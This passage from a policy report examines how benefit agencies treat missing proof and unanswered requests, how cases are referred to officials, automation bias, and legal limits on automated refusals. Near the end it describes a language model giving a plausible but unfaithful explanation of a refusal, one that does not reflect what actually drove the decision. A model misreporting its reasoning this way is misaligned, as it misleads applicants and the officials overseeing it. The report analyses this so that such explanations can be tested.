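The shares total slightly more than 100% because of rounding. Procedural removals outnumbered findings of ineligibility by about three to one and affected roughly 850,000 people in one month. State rates ranged from 4% to 46%. States record renewals differently, so these rates don't reliably rank them, but differences that large suggest that a state's own procedures strongly affect who loses coverage.

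Sometimes the state is the one that has not answered. Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *H.R. 1 Readiness Tracker Update* (2026) finds that the share of renewals pending in the median state rose from 4.3% in the second quarter of 2025 to 7.0% in the first quarter of 2026. A state must continue a person's coverage until it finds the person ineligible, so a renewal backlog costs the state money but does less harm to people than a backlog of new applications, which leaves applicants uninsured.

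### The 2026 work-requirement rule

From 1 January 2027, many more people will have to prove something to keep Medicaid. A law passed in July 2025 requires certain low-income adults aged 19 to 64 to spend at least 80 hours a month on work, education or community service, unless an exception applies. The rule that CMS (2026) issued to implement it sets out what happens when a state can't tell whether someone has complied:

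1. **Data check.** The state looks at the information it already has. At renewal, if that is not enough, it sends a form and allows at least 30 days for a reply.
2. **Notice.** If the state still cannot verify compliance, it sends a "notice of noncompliance". The notice must explain which months count, how to prove compliance or an exception, how to send the proof, the deadline, and what happens if the person does not respond.
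3. **Thirty days to respond.** The period starts when the person receives the notice. The state assumes that this is five days after the date on it, unless the person shows otherwise. People already enrolled stay covered.
4. **Disenrolment.** If no adequate proof arrives, the state must check whether the person qualifies for Medicaid on any other ground. If not, it refuses the application or ends the coverage, with written reasons and a right to a hearing.
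5. **New application.** The person can apply again at any time, and the state may not hold the earlier outcome against them.

Suppose an enrolled person gets a notice dated 1 March. The state treats it as received on 6 March, so the 30 days end on 4 April. Coverage must then end by 31 May. If the state removed her because she did not send the information, she has another 90 days, until 29 August, to send it and have her case reconsidered without a new application. An applicant who is refused has to apply again.

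These steps are far better than Michigan's or Indiana's. The state has to use its own data first, name the missing proof, keep paying during the inquiry and allow a late reply. But people who don't reply still lose their health coverage, and the state's notice labels them noncompliant when the state knows only that it could not verify what they did. The state will treat a cleaner who works 100 hours a month for cash and misses the letter the same as someone who did nothing.

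The data check will matter greatly because anyone it clears does not need to reply. KFF's *Medicaid and CHIP Eligibility, Enrollment, and Renewal Policies* reports that half of states run Medicaid and food assistance eligibility on integrated systems, but only 15 states use verified income data from food assistance to enrol people in Medicaid or renew their coverage. Those data can also show that someone is working or exempt. States may ask CMS for a temporary exemption to give them more time to prepare, but it cannot last beyond 2028.

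### Rules for settling doubt

Under the Medicaid rule, missing proof leads to a refusal once the deadline has passed. US Social Security has a more gradual procedure for disability claims (20 CFR 404.1520b). If the evidence conflicts, officials first weigh it and see whether they can decide anyway. If they can't, or if there is too little evidence, they may contact the claimant's doctor again, request existing records, pay for a medical examination, or ask the claimant or others for information. If these efforts fail, they decide on the evidence they have.

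Claimants must prove that they are disabled, so those who provide little evidence will usually be refused. But the official must still weigh whatever the file contains, and a claimant with strong hospital records can win despite leaving one letter unanswered. Automatically refusing everyone who misses a deadline would mean ignoring those records.

Veterans get a further advantage under 38 U.S.C. § 5107, which requires the Department of Veterans Affairs to give the claimant the benefit of the doubt when the evidence for and against a point is in approximate balance. In an ordinary civil claim, the side with the burden of proof loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. If the veterans' rule applied to the rent supplement, the applicant would get the money when her stated income of 1,380 and the tax office's figure of 1,610 seemed equally credible after the city had investigated.

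The rule favors claimants only slightly. It lowers the required probability that a claim is valid from just above 0.5 to roughly 0.5, whereas with losses of 10 and 4 the city would pay any claim above 0.29. The rule also applies only when there is evidence on both sides, so it does not help a veteran who offers no evidence of an injury.

### Paying first and checking later

The US food assistance program makes provisional awards to households in urgent need. A household with a gross monthly income under $150 and no more than $100 in cash and savings, for example, must get benefits within seven days. The agency must verify the applicant's identity but can postpone other checks it can't finish in time. It must normally complete those checks before paying benefits for later months.

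This limits what either side can lose. If the city paid the rent applicant 200 for one month and asked for her payslip before the second payment, it could lose at most 200. If 20% of such applicants turned out to be ineligible and the city recovered nothing, its average loss would be 40 per applicant. But an eligible applicant who never manages to reply would still lose her supplement in the second month, so the city would have to keep trying to reach her before then.

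A provisional award can end very badly for the recipient, as happened in the Netherlands. Parents there received childcare benefit as an advance, and the tax authority worked out their final entitlement afterwards. They had to prove their childcare costs and that they had paid their own share. For years, if part of that proof was missing, the authority often treated the parent as entitled to nothing and reclaimed the full year's benefit.

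Suppose a year of childcare cost €12,000, the benefit covered €10,000, and the parent could prove she had paid €11,500. A proportional calculation would give her 11,500/12,000 of the benefit, so she would owe about €417. The all-or-nothing approach left such a parent owing the full €10,000, which was more likely to ruin a family because they had already spent the money on childcare.

The highest Dutch administrative court accepted this approach until October 2019, when it ruled that the authority could take account of the costs a parent had actually paid. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and the government resigned the following month. Tens of thousands of parents have since been recognised as victims.

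The debt was so large because the rule about missing proof turned a small gap into a complete loss of entitlement. An agency that pays provisionally should tell the applicant so clearly, check the missing fact soon, and reclaim only the part of the award that the fact affects. If it waits a year and then demands everything back, the applicant would have been safer with an early refusal.

### When the agency does not answer

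Applicants for permits and licences have often sent everything and are instead waiting for the agency to answer. Under Article 13 of the EU Services Directive of 2006, authorities must set and publish a time limit for deciding whether a business may provide a service. They can extend it once if the case is complex. If they still have not answered by the deadline, the authorisation counts as granted, which is called tacit approval.

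The time limit starts only when the authority has all the documents, and the authority must tell the applicant as quickly as possible if something is missing. An applicant therefore can't get a licence by leaving out an unfavourable document and waiting. Member states may choose a different default where "overriding reasons relating to the public interest" justify it. Those reasons include protecting the interests of third parties.

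That exception makes sense when one compares the harm from delay with the harm from unsafe approvals. Suppose 1% of applicants are unsafe, and delaying a licence does 10 units of harm to each safe applicant. Delaying everyone does an average of 9.9 units of harm per applicant. Approving everyone does an average of 0.01 × H, where H is the harm from one unsafe approval, so tacit approval is better as long as H is below 990. H may well be that low for a hairdresser's licence, since an inspector can visit later and close the shop. For a store of explosives, one unsafe approval could do more harm than all the delays.

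US federal law nevertheless uses a similar default for guns. A licensed dealer must request a background check on the buyer. If the system has neither approved nor denied the sale after three business days, the dealer may go ahead, although some states impose stricter rules. Without a time limit, officials could prevent a lawful purchase by not finishing the check, and buyers would have to wait whenever a court record was incomplete.

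In 2015, a man later convicted of murdering nine people at a church in Charleston, South Carolina, was able to buy his pistol because the FBI had not finished his background check within three business days. He had admitted to possessing drugs, which should have barred him, but the examiner had not obtained the police report in time. A 2022 law allows up to ten business days for buyers under 21 if a juvenile record might disqualify them. The buyer's complaint about delay is legitimate, but other people bear the risk of a mistaken sale, and refusing the buyer later cannot undo a shooting. An unfinished check should therefore hold up the sale, and the buyer should have a quick way to force a decision.

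The law can make an agency pay for its delays and still protect the public by not approving applications automatically. Dutch law generally entitles applicants to a daily payment from an authority that is still late after a formal reminder. At the least, an agency should not refuse an application because of its own delay. The Medicaid regulations explicitly forbid a state to refuse someone because it has not decided within its own time limit. Indiana's call centres would have broken such a rule whenever they recommended refusals to appear to meet their deadlines.

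### When the default should favour the applicant

The case for paying is strongest when the agency caused the lack of an answer or could find the answer itself. If the city's letter came back undelivered, or the city hasn't read the documents the applicant sent, her failure to reply is not evidence of her income. If the city could have looked up her wages, it should bear the consequences of not doing so, as the department did in *Kerr*.

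Existing recipients also have a stronger claim than new applicants. They have proved their eligibility once, they rely on the money, and in Indiana the neediest of them were the most likely to drop out. An agency should therefore continue payments while it tries a second way of reaching them. It can't keep paying indefinitely, because some recipients move away, find work or die.

Fraud limits this generosity. During the pandemic, the United States at first let people claim a new form of unemployment aid largely on their own word. The Government Accountability Office estimated in 2023 that fraud across all unemployment programmes had cost between $100 billion and $135 billion. Some of that money went to criminals using stolen identities, who could file many claims at once and were unlikely to repay anything. Paying by default whenever nobody answers would have helped them.

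The food assistance rule deals with part of this problem by requiring proof of identity before the first payment, even in an emergency. The rent supplement could reasonably do the same, and hold back payment when several applications share a bank account or the applicant's documents look forged. Unlike these signs, a missing payslip is not a specific reason for suspicion. Even if the city stops paying because a payslip is missing, it should not add a penalty unless it has evidence of intent.

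For the applicant whose payslip is late, the city could first search the wage data and phone her. If it has confirmed her identity and address and found nothing to contradict her stated income, it could pay her for one month while it keeps trying to verify that income. If no proof has arrived by then, it could stop paying, record her income as unverified, and let her reopen the claim within 90 days with her original date. This would be too generous for someone whose identity the city cannot confirm, and too harsh for someone who has explained that her employer closed and no payslip exists.

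## Referring cases to an official

Some applications still need an official's decision after the city has applied its rules, searched other records and written to the applicant. Two pieces of evidence may conflict, with no third source to settle the matter, or a rule may have more than one defensible reading. Referring the case helps only if the official can see what needs deciding and has time to decide it.

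### What the official needs to see

Take the mother whose son spends half of each week with his father. The software could send an official her whole file marked "manual review required", and the official would then have to repeat the checks the software had already made. A more useful referral would look like this:

> Does the applicant's son count as her "dependent child"? He is nine, and both parents agree that he spends half of each week with her and half with his father. She is 38, lives in the city and earns 1,200 a month, according to both her March payslip and the tax office. She qualifies if half the week is enough, but not if he has to live mainly with her. The city's guidance does not cover equal care. The school's records, checked on 3 June, list both addresses. Nobody has looked for a court order about custody. The decision is due by 30 June.

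The official has one question to answer and doesn't need to check the applicant's income again. The note lists the outcome under each reading, which a rules engine can calculate, without indicating which reading is right. It also omits any estimate of her chance of being eligible, because an official could easily take a figure such as 0.3 as advice to refuse. If a fact were in dispute, the note would list each account with its source and the resulting outcome.

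Preparing the file this well could save a lot of time. Paul Shute, who used to direct benefits automation at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), told the news outlet The War Horse that gathering evidence, interpreting it and giving the veteran a decision took up about 86% of the time a claim was pending. The decision itself was one of the quickest parts.

### What a wrong suggestion does

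Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough scrutiny. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of wrong suggestions on 125 caseworkers at Los Angeles nonprofits that help people claim benefits. Each caseworker answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about California's food assistance rules. A control group worked alone, while the others saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers had fixed the suggestions in advance, so they controlled how many were wrong.

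At least some caseworkers received a wrong chatbot suggestion on 35 of the questions. Caseworkers working alone got 38% of these questions right. A correct suggestion raised that to 73%, and a wrong one cut it to about 20%. Wrong suggestions did the most damage on easy questions, where they reduced accuracy by about two-thirds. Caseworkers could hardly tell a good chatbot from a bad one. The correlation between the chatbot's perceived and actual accuracy was only 0.04.

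Even so, the caseworkers did better with suggestions than without them. The worst chatbots, right 53% to 73% of the time, still raised accuracy across the whole test by 8 percentage points. On easy questions, however, a correct suggestion raised accuracy by about 10 points and a wrong one lowered it by about 50, so suggestions would help only if more than five in six were right. That estimate is based on just four questions, but it is a reason not to offer a suggestion when an official would probably get the answer right alone.

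People also reject good advice. When every suggestion was correct, the caseworkers still got only 65% of the hard questions right.

Errors against the applicant may be especially hard to correct. In Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, education experts reviewed student work that came with a deliberately inaccurate score. When the score was too harsh, the experts' revised scores were 22% further from the correct score if the original was labelled as AI-generated than if it was labelled as a person's.

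Experience with a task seems to partly protect people from automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker bias, or none, in studies where experts did a task from their own work. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) estimated that cadets at the US military academy followed wrong AI advice 8.3% of the time on an easy identification task, compared with 18.2% for the general public. But the Los Angeles caseworkers had four years' experience on average, and those with more experience did only slightly better.

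An agency also encourages automation bias if its software lets officials accept a suggestion with one click but requires a written justification to reject it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort.

### Flagging gaps instead of recommending outcomes

*Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) tested a tool that helps adjudicators write follow-up questions but does not suggest an outcome. Eight of Colorado's unemployment adjudicators worked through past claims by people who had quit their jobs, using the tool in alternate weeks. One language model listed points to follow up, such as a conflict between the worker's account and the employer's. The adjudicator chose from the list or added other points, and a second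 model drafted questions for the worker or the employer. Reviewers then compared the questionnaires without knowing which had involved AI.

The adjudicators used the drafts unchanged only 22% of the time, and the reviewers preferred the edited versions to the model's drafts. With the tool, adjudicators asked an average of 4.3 questions instead of 3.8, though they did not contact people more often. The tool saved an average of only four seconds per questionnaire and did not measurably improve quality overall. But it seemed to help two adjudicators who said it often showed them points they would have missed.

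Magesh and colleagues found little sign of automation bias. This is encouraging, but the trial was not a hard test, because nobody planted mistakes in the tool's output and the adjudicators had no backlog to clear.

Flags can also mislead people by omission. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites studies of aviation and monitoring that found people overlook problems an automated system has failed to flag. An official who receives a list of two missing facts may not look for a third. The referral about the nine-year-old therefore mentions the court order that nobody has looked for.

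When the rule is unclear, the software can set out arguments for each reading. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) compared this with a single recommendation. In the study, 450 members of the public reported illegal social media posts and chose the provision of German law that each post broke. One group saw a recommended provision with a short reason, and another saw arguments for and against several provisions. When the AI was wrong, people who saw the arguments chose the right provision more often than people who saw the recommendation. People decided faster with the recommendation when it was right.

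None of these experiments compared flags with recommended outcomes, so they can't show directly which works better. Flags and competing readings are the safer choice because the cases that reach an official are the ones the software could not settle, and its recommendations are least reliable there. A recommendation that is usually right may still improve average accuracy more than a list of gaps does. A suggestion that the official can check in seconds, such as that a payslip covers the wrong month, does little harm. An agency that wants a second opinion from its software can show it after the official has recorded a decision.

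### When referrals exceed capacity

Suppose the city receives 10,000 applications a month and refers 2,500 of them to officials, who can decide only 2,000. The backlog grows by 500 a month. If officials take cases in order, a new referral waits one month for every 2,000 cases in the backlog.

| After | Backlog | Wait for a new referral |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 500 | about 1 week |
| 4 months | 2,000 | about 4 weeks |
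| 6 months | 3,000 | about 6 weeks |
| 12 months | 6,000 | about 13 weeks |

US food assistance rules generally give an agency 30 days to decide an application. Under that deadline, the city would be late with almost every new referral after four months, even if no case needed another document. Its overall on-time rate could still look high, because the 7,500 people whose cases the software decides immediately would all count as on time.

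Real agencies have fallen much further behind. Magesh and colleagues report that the share of US unemployment benefits paid on time fell from 90% to 52% during the pandemic. As of 2017, injured veterans appealing disability decisions waited five to seven years on average, and an estimated 7% died waiting.

*Due Process on Hold* (2026), which models access to US food assistance as a queue, treats new AI tools as ways to shorten each case or let people serve themselves. The city's officials would have to work 25% faster just to stop the backlog from growing, and the Colorado trial gives little reason to expect a drafting tool to speed them up that much.

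Sending officials fewer cases is more promising. If 700 of the 2,500 monthly referrals lack only a document that the software could request itself, officials would receive 1,800 instead, and the backlog would shrink by 200 a month. Clearing the backlog of 3,000 cases would take 15 months at that rate, so the city would still need temporary staff. It could also settle some cases together. If 300 cases depend on whether a child who lives with the applicant for half the week counts as "dependent", a senior official can decide that once, publish the answer as guidance, and let the software apply it to all 300.

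If the city has too few officials to keep up with the queue, it should not let the software decide less certain cases, because that would lead to wrongful refusals. Rushing officials carries a similar risk. If 20 officials each have 150 hours a month for this work, they can spend 90 minutes on each of 2,000 cases but only 72 minutes on each of 2,500. *The VA's Race to Shrink Its Backlog Is Leading to 'Egregious' Mistakes* (Katz, 2026) describes wrongful denials, inaccurate decisions and long appeals at an agency under similar pressure.

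### Automating grants but not refusals

Some agencies let software approve an application but leave every possible refusal to a person. New Zealand does this when people reapply for Jobseeker Support, its unemployment benefit. Work and Income's *Automated Decision-Making for Jobseeker Support reapplications* lists the conditions. The person must:

- have confirmed their circumstances in the 13 weeks before the benefit expires, with no changes;
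- have submitted the form before that date;
- have no partner;
- have attended a seminar about work after submitting the form, or discussed work with the agency in those 13 weeks.

The software renews the benefit if all of these are met. Staff handle everyone else, and the software never declines anyone.

Canada's immigration department sorts applications for visitor visas in a similar way. It started with applications from China and India in 2018 and later extended the system to other countries. For the most routine applications, software approves the applicant's eligibility, and an officer then checks for other obstacles, such as a criminal record, before making the final decision. Officers assess all other applications in full. The software cannot refuse an application or recommend a refusal.

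This design fits the earlier finding that wrongful refusals usually do more harm than wrongful grants. It also prevents a missing fact from causing an automatic refusal, though the applicant may have to wait longer.

The main objection is that the people left in the slow queue are treated unequally. Suppose 1,500 of the 2,500 people referred each month in the city's example are eligible. Those 1,500 wait six weeks for money that other eligible people get the same day. Some may be waiting for reasons that have little to do with doubt about their case. A New Zealander with a partner always has to wait for staff, however simple the reapplication. If software learns from past approvals which applications are "routine", applicants from countries with high refusal rates in the past will get fewer quick approvals.

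The agency can reply that the fast route also helps the people who don't get to use it. If officials had to decide all 10,000 applications, the backlog would grow by 8,000 a month instead of 500. This is a good answer as long as the agency keeps its officials. If it automates three-quarters of its grants and then dismisses three-quarters of its staff, the people in the slow queue gain nothing. The agency should therefore publish how long each group waits, and drop any condition for the fast route that doesn't help identify eligible people.

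Officials may also see the referral itself as a bad sign, because they know the software has already approved the easy cases. The city could mix a random sample of clearly eligible applicants into the officials' queue without marking them. Officials could not then assume that every case is doubtful, and the city would learn how often they refuse people who qualify. A sample of 100 a month would take up 5% of the officials' capacity, and those 100 people would have to wait, so the city should put them near the front of the queue.

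### The German free-text field

In Germany, taxpayers can take their own case out of full automation. Since 2017, tax offices have been able to issue an assessment entirely by computer unless there is a reason for an official to look at it. The Fiscal Code requires the tax return to include a field where taxpayers can give information that they think calls for an official's attention, and any entry there counts as such a reason.

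The field is useful because the taxpayer may know about a problem that the software can't detect. For example, a person might enter ordinary numbers for a deduction that rests on a disputed reading of the law. On the rent supplement form, the mother could tick "yes" for a dependent child and explain in the field that he lives with her half the week. Without the field, the software would treat her application as complete and unambiguous.

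The field won't help people who don't realise that their situation is unusual. If a tenth of the city's applicants used it, it would add as many as 1,000 cases a month to a queue that is already too long. The form can reduce unnecessary entries by giving examples of what belongs in the field. Software could sort the entries by topic, but an official should read each one, because the field exists for facts the software may misunderstand.

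### Legal limits on decisions without an official

Several legal systems restrict decisions in which no person takes part.

| Law | When an agency may decide without an official |
|---|---|
| EU data protection law (GDPR), Article 22 | For significant decisions, when a law authorises it and protects the person's interests, or with explicit consent or for a contract |
| UK law since February 2026 | Generally allowed with safeguards, but stricter for sensitive data such as health records |
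| Germany, section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act (VwVfG) | When a legal provision permits it and the decision involves no discretion or room for judgement |
| Finland, rules in force since May 2023 | When the case needs no individual judgement, or an official has already supplied it |
| Canada, Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Only when the decision's expected impact is in the lower two of four levels |

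Under these rules, the outcome often depends on what counts as human involvement. The UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* treats a decision as fully automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". The role of an official who approves 200 refusals an hour would probably not count as meaningful. In a December 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's highest court similarly held that, under the GDPR, producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to offer a contract. Automation bias is therefore also a legal problem, because an agency whose officials nearly always follow the software's recommendation could face the same argument.

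Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the UK's move from a general prohibition on automated decisions, with narrow exceptions, to a more permissive system. A person affected by a significant automated decision must still be able to comment on it, contest it and have someone intervene. *New ICO guidance on ADM*, the law firm Slaughter and May's account of draft guidance from the UK data protection regulator, notes that the rules remain stricter for special category data, which include health information. A rent supplement based on income and age would therefore be easier to automate than a disability benefit.

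Germany's section 35a would rule out automating the decision about the nine-year-old if the law left officials room for judgement on what "dependent" means. But a separate code governs most German social benefits. Like German tax law, it lets software decide unless there is a reason for an official to handle the case.

Finland requires people to write the rules for automated decisions in advance, based on the law, so an agency cannot use a model that learns its own rules from past cases. An agency may generally automate a decision only if the person affected can request a free review by a human. Decisions that give applicants everything they asked for are exempt, which makes approvals easier to automate than refusals.

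Canada's directive uses a questionnaire to set its levels, asking about effects on people's rights, health and finances, and how easily those effects can be reversed. At the upper two levels, a person must make the final decision.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which include those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The makers of these systems must manage risks, document the system, and design it so that people can oversee it and stay aware of automation bias. Before first using such a system, an authority must assess how it will affect people's fundamental rights. The authority must also assign oversight to people with the training and power to do it, keep logs, and tell the people affected that the system is being used.

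These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the National Law Review reports that an amendment that took effect in July 2026 moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. The duties also do not apply to every benefit system, because the Act's definition of AI is not meant to cover software that only carries out rules written by people. A conventional rules engine may therefore fall outside the Act, even if it refuses thousands of people.

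### Michigan's AI reader for food assistance

Michigan now uses AI to review food assistance cases before it pays benefits. The Michigan Case Accuracy Review Assistant (MiCARA) combines AI with fixed rules to find possible errors and inconsistencies. According to States Newsroom's *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026), it runs on a Google platform, and staff remain responsible for every decision. By contrast, MiDAS, the state's unemployment system, could issue fraud findings without human involvement.

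Blake reports in *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* that the MiCARA software reviewed 17,500 cases in three months and identified $150,000 in potential payment errors, or about $9 per case. State officials have not disclosed how often it flags correct cases, and nobody can judge the tool without that figure. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 cases contain an error, and the software flags 80 of them along with 10% of the 900 correct cases. Of the 170 flagged cases, 90 would be correct, so an official who assumed that every flag meant an error would be wrong about more than half of them.

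States have a financial reason to look harder for payment errors than for wrongful refusals. Under the law passed in July 2025, most states with a payment error rate of 6% or more will eventually have to pay 5% to 15% of the cost of benefits. The national rate was 10.62% in the 2025 financial year. The payment error rate counts overpayments and underpayments, while a separate measure covers wrongful refusals. Magesh and colleagues write that 44% of refusals are incorrect by that separate measure. If an official refuses an eligible family whose case was flagged, the state's payment error rate does not rise and may fall.

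Michigan's officials have also blurred the difference between error and fraud. David Knezek, the department's chief operating officer, told state senators that the tool helps staff target the cases "most likely for fraud", although most payment errors are unintentional. An official who opens a case with that label starts with an accusation. A neutral flag would list the two figures, 1,610 on the payslip and 1,380 on the form.

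Nevada has spent about $1 million on software from SAS, a company that claimants sued over MiDAS. The software gives each potential error a risk score, and SAS says it helped staff find $130,000 in monthly overpayments in its first two months. Nevada says the software has not led to any mistaken refusals or delays. Both states could test their tools by having staff review a mix of flagged cases and randomly chosen unflagged ones, without seeing which were flagged.

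### Automated veterans' claims

The VA uses automation to prepare claims for its staff and to decide some claims entirely. Its Automated Decision Support tool gathers and summarises evidence, and staff decide the veteran's disability rating. *As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans’ claims soar* (Hogan, 2026), a November investigation, reports employees' accounts of mistakes by an automated tool that can cause errors and delay or deny benefits. In July, a member of Congress had already said that VA staff were reporting incorrect information from claims technology, according to *AI won’t replace human claims processors, VA officials say* (Robles, 2026).

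Staff are well placed to notice such mistakes, but their accounts can't show how common the mistakes are. In 2023 VA's inspector general reviewed automated evidence summaries for high blood pressure claims. *VA’s Automated Benefits System Made Errors*, from the military officers' association MOAA, reports that 27% of claims had errors. The software had failed to recognise some data. Summaries also left out the place or time of a reading, though a reading from an emergency room may not reflect a veteran's usual blood pressure. An official who sees only the summary can't tell that this context is missing.

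VA's software handles some survivors' claims from start to finish. It extracts data from documents such as death certificates, applies coded rules, and issues the decision and letter when it grants a claim, according to Task & Purpose, a military news site. In its April 2026 review, VA's inspector general (VA OIG) found problems in about 8,000 of 8,100 automated decisions. It describes most of the problems as omitted favourable findings, incomplete summaries of the evidence and incorrect formatting. It found legal errors in at least 2% of the decisions, which led to an estimated $2.7 million in improper payments. *Audit finds VA automation glitch ruined 98% of veteran survivors' benefits claims* (Weston, 2026) makes these findings sound as if nearly every family got the wrong result.

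The lesser faults can still matter, because a finding in a claimant's favour generally binds VA officials who decide later claims. The legal errors show that people still need to check automated decisions even when VA automates only grants. The inspector general found that VA reviewed the quality of automated claims less rigorously than that of traditional ones, and that the errors will recur until VA corrects the software's rules. VA officials therefore need to examine a regular sample of the claims that the software does not refer to anyone.

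## Reasons, correction and appeal

When an agency refuses an application because something is missing, the agency may have made the mistake. Often only the applicant can point this out, and to do so she has to know what the agency thinks is missing. Indiana's automated welfare system, which denied benefits even to people who had replied, led to a court ruling on how much an agency must tell applicants.

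### Indiana's "failure to cooperate" notices

Sheila Perdue, who had nerve damage in both ears, had received food assistance and Medicaid for several years when Indiana required her to renew both in December 2007. The Court of Appeals of Indiana's *Sheila Perdue, et al. v. Anne W. Murphy, et al* (2010) recounts her allegations. The state interviewed her by telephone, refused her request to meet in person, and would not help with her paperwork when she went to one of its offices. She sent some documents anyway, but in January 2008 she got a letter ending her Medicaid for "failure to cooperate" in establishing her eligibility and verifying her income. She could not tell what she had done wrong and did not appeal.

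Staff picked such reasons from a list of codes. Earlier, the state had sent people a form with boxes ticked for the documents it wanted, as many as 20 to 30 according to the ACLU (2012), which brought the case. The Indiana Supreme Court rejected the state's argument that its form, instructions and refusal letter together gave enough notice. It held that giving people information from which they might deduce the reason "is no process at all" (*Perdue v. Gargano*, 2012, excerpted by the Indiana Office of Court Services). The court found that the notices for food assistance, cash aid and Medicaid all violated due process.

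This matters because the state made filing errors of its own. An estimated 1.2% of the documents it received stayed unindexed, so staff could not match them to a case. If each document independently had that chance of not being indexed, someone who correctly sent 25 would have about a 26% chance (1 − 0.988²⁵) of having at least one go unmatched. If the only reason she was given was "failure to cooperate", she would have to prove on appeal that she had sent all 25 on time. The Court of Appeals of Indiana noted that the state could not explain why a caseworker who had found a document missing could not name it.

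The state won on another point. Federal law bars households from food assistance if they "refuse" to cooperate, and the lower courts had reasoned that someone who tries to comply and fails has not refused. The Indiana Supreme Court reversed, holding that federal law lets the state deny food assistance to applicants who fail to cooperate. According to Midpage's case summary, *Perdue v. Gargano* (2012), the state based its argument on a federal statute and a regulation. The result is workable, because an agency that could never deny an application for missing proof would have to leave it open indefinitely. Indiana still had to tell applicants which document was missing.

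The court also ruled that Perdue was entitled to reasonable accommodation of her disability, though not necessarily to a caseworker. The state had argued that she had not shown she was eligible for benefits. The judges answered that an agency doesn't know who is eligible until it has decided, so it must accommodate every disabled applicant during the process.

### What a refusal has to state

The plaintiffs listed four ways a finding of "failure to cooperate" could be wrong. For each one, the notice has to contain the information an applicant would need to catch the mistake.

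| What may have gone wrong | What would reveal it |
|---|---|
| She sent the document and the agency lost it | The missing item, and a list of what the agency received |
| The agency had no right to ask for it | The rule that requires it |
| She sent something else that proves the same fact | What the agency received and why that was not enough |
| The agency never properly asked | The date of each request and how the agency sent it |

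If the agency made no mistake, she needs one more thing, which is how to put the gap right and by when.

Suppose the city has now refused the rent supplement applicant who never sent her payslip. An Indiana-style notice would read:

> Your application for a rent supplement has been denied. Reason: failure to cooperate in establishing eligibility.

She might conclude that she earns too much, or that the city has accused her of something. A better notice would be:

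> 15 June. We have refused your application for a rent supplement because we have no proof of your income for March. We have not found that you earn too much. Your monthly income must be below 1,500, and section 4 of the rent supplement rules requires proof of it. You told us you earn 1,380. On 14 April we asked you, by letter and text, for your March payslip, a bank statement showing your wages, or a letter from your employer. We have received your application form, your tenancy agreement and your child's birth certificate. On 20 May we searched the tax office's wage records and found nothing for you for March. If you send the payslip, the bank statement or the employer's letter by 13 September, we will reopen this application without a new form, and if you qualify we will pay you from the day you first applied. If you have already sent one of these, tell us when and how, and we will look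 for it. If you can't get any of them, call us. You can also appeal by 15 July if you think we are wrong, and you can send a document at the same time.

The second sentence distinguishes a procedural refusal from a finding that she is ineligible, which could matter later if another agency or the city's own software treats the refusal as evidence about her income. The list of documents lets her notice at once if the city has lost one. The notice is longer than Indiana's, but software that already holds these facts can fill them in with almost no extra work.

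### Automatic corrections to US tax returns

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, sends several million notices a year correcting what it regards as mathematical or clerical errors, including omissions. If a parent claims a tax credit for a child but leaves out the child's Social Security number, the IRS can remove the credit and charge the extra tax immediately, without the formal notice that would normally let the parent go to the Tax Court first.

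She has 60 days to ask the IRS to reverse the change. If she asks in time, the IRS must reverse it, and must use the ordinary procedure if it still thinks she owes the money. If she misses the deadline, she usually has to pay, claim a refund and then sue for it. Taxpayer Advocate Service's *A Win for Taxpayers* (2025), a blog post by the IRS's internal watchdog, criticizes some notices for leaving out the 60-day limit. Others listed several possible errors without identifying which one applied, or reported that a dependent's number was "missing or invalid". A parent can't tell from that wording whether she needs to supply a number she left out or find out why the IRS rejected a correct one.

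U.S. Congress' *Public Law 119–39* (2025) sets stricter requirements for notices sent after 25 November 2026. The IRS must describe the error in plain language, identify the line of the return, and show how each affected figure changes. A notice that lists several alternative errors does not count as specific. The notice must show the last day to object in bold 14-point type beside the taxpayer's address on the first page. Taxpayers must be able to object by telephone, online, in writing or in person.

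The law does not change the default outcome. Even a clear notice still goes to the taxpayer's last known address, and the correction still becomes final if she has moved and never sees it. The law also does not require the IRS to check last year's return for a missing number before it removes a credit. It does require a trial of certified or registered mail, with a report to Congress on how many corrections the IRS reverses for each type of error. Those figures could show which automatic corrections are least reliable.

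### Fluent explanations and decision logs

A language model could write the better notice above, but it might give the wrong reason. Suppose a model infers from the job title in an applicant's file that she earns over 1,500, and refuses her. Staff then ask it to explain the refusal in a letter. Working from the file and the outcome, it gives the most plausible reason it can find, which is the missing payslip. The letter would be clear and polite, but sending the payslip might not change the decision.

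The model produces an explanation the same way it produces any other text, so the explanation may not describe what led to the earlier answer. Having the model write out its reasoning before it answers helps somewhat. Watanabe and colleagues found many of the silently assumed values in their medical cases by reading such reasoning. But a model may still leave out something that influenced it, so its written reasoning can give an investigator leads but is weak evidence of how it reached the answer.

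The city can test the letter's explanation by adding a payslip for 1,380 to a copy of the file and running the case again. If the model still refuses the application, the missing payslip was not the whole reason. If the model grants it, the explanation has passed one test, though the model might still be relying on something improper in other cases.

A log kept at the time of the decision is better evidence. For the payslip case it might look like this:

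| Entry | Recorded value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Resident | true | Tenancy agreement, received 20 March |
| Dependent child | true | Birth certificate, received 20 March |
| Income < 1,500 | unknown | 1,380 stated on the form, no proof |
| Attempts to find out | no result | Letter and text on 14 April, wage search on 20 May |
| Rules | version 7 | In force from 1 January |
| If income is proved below 1,500 | grant | Calculated by the rules engine |
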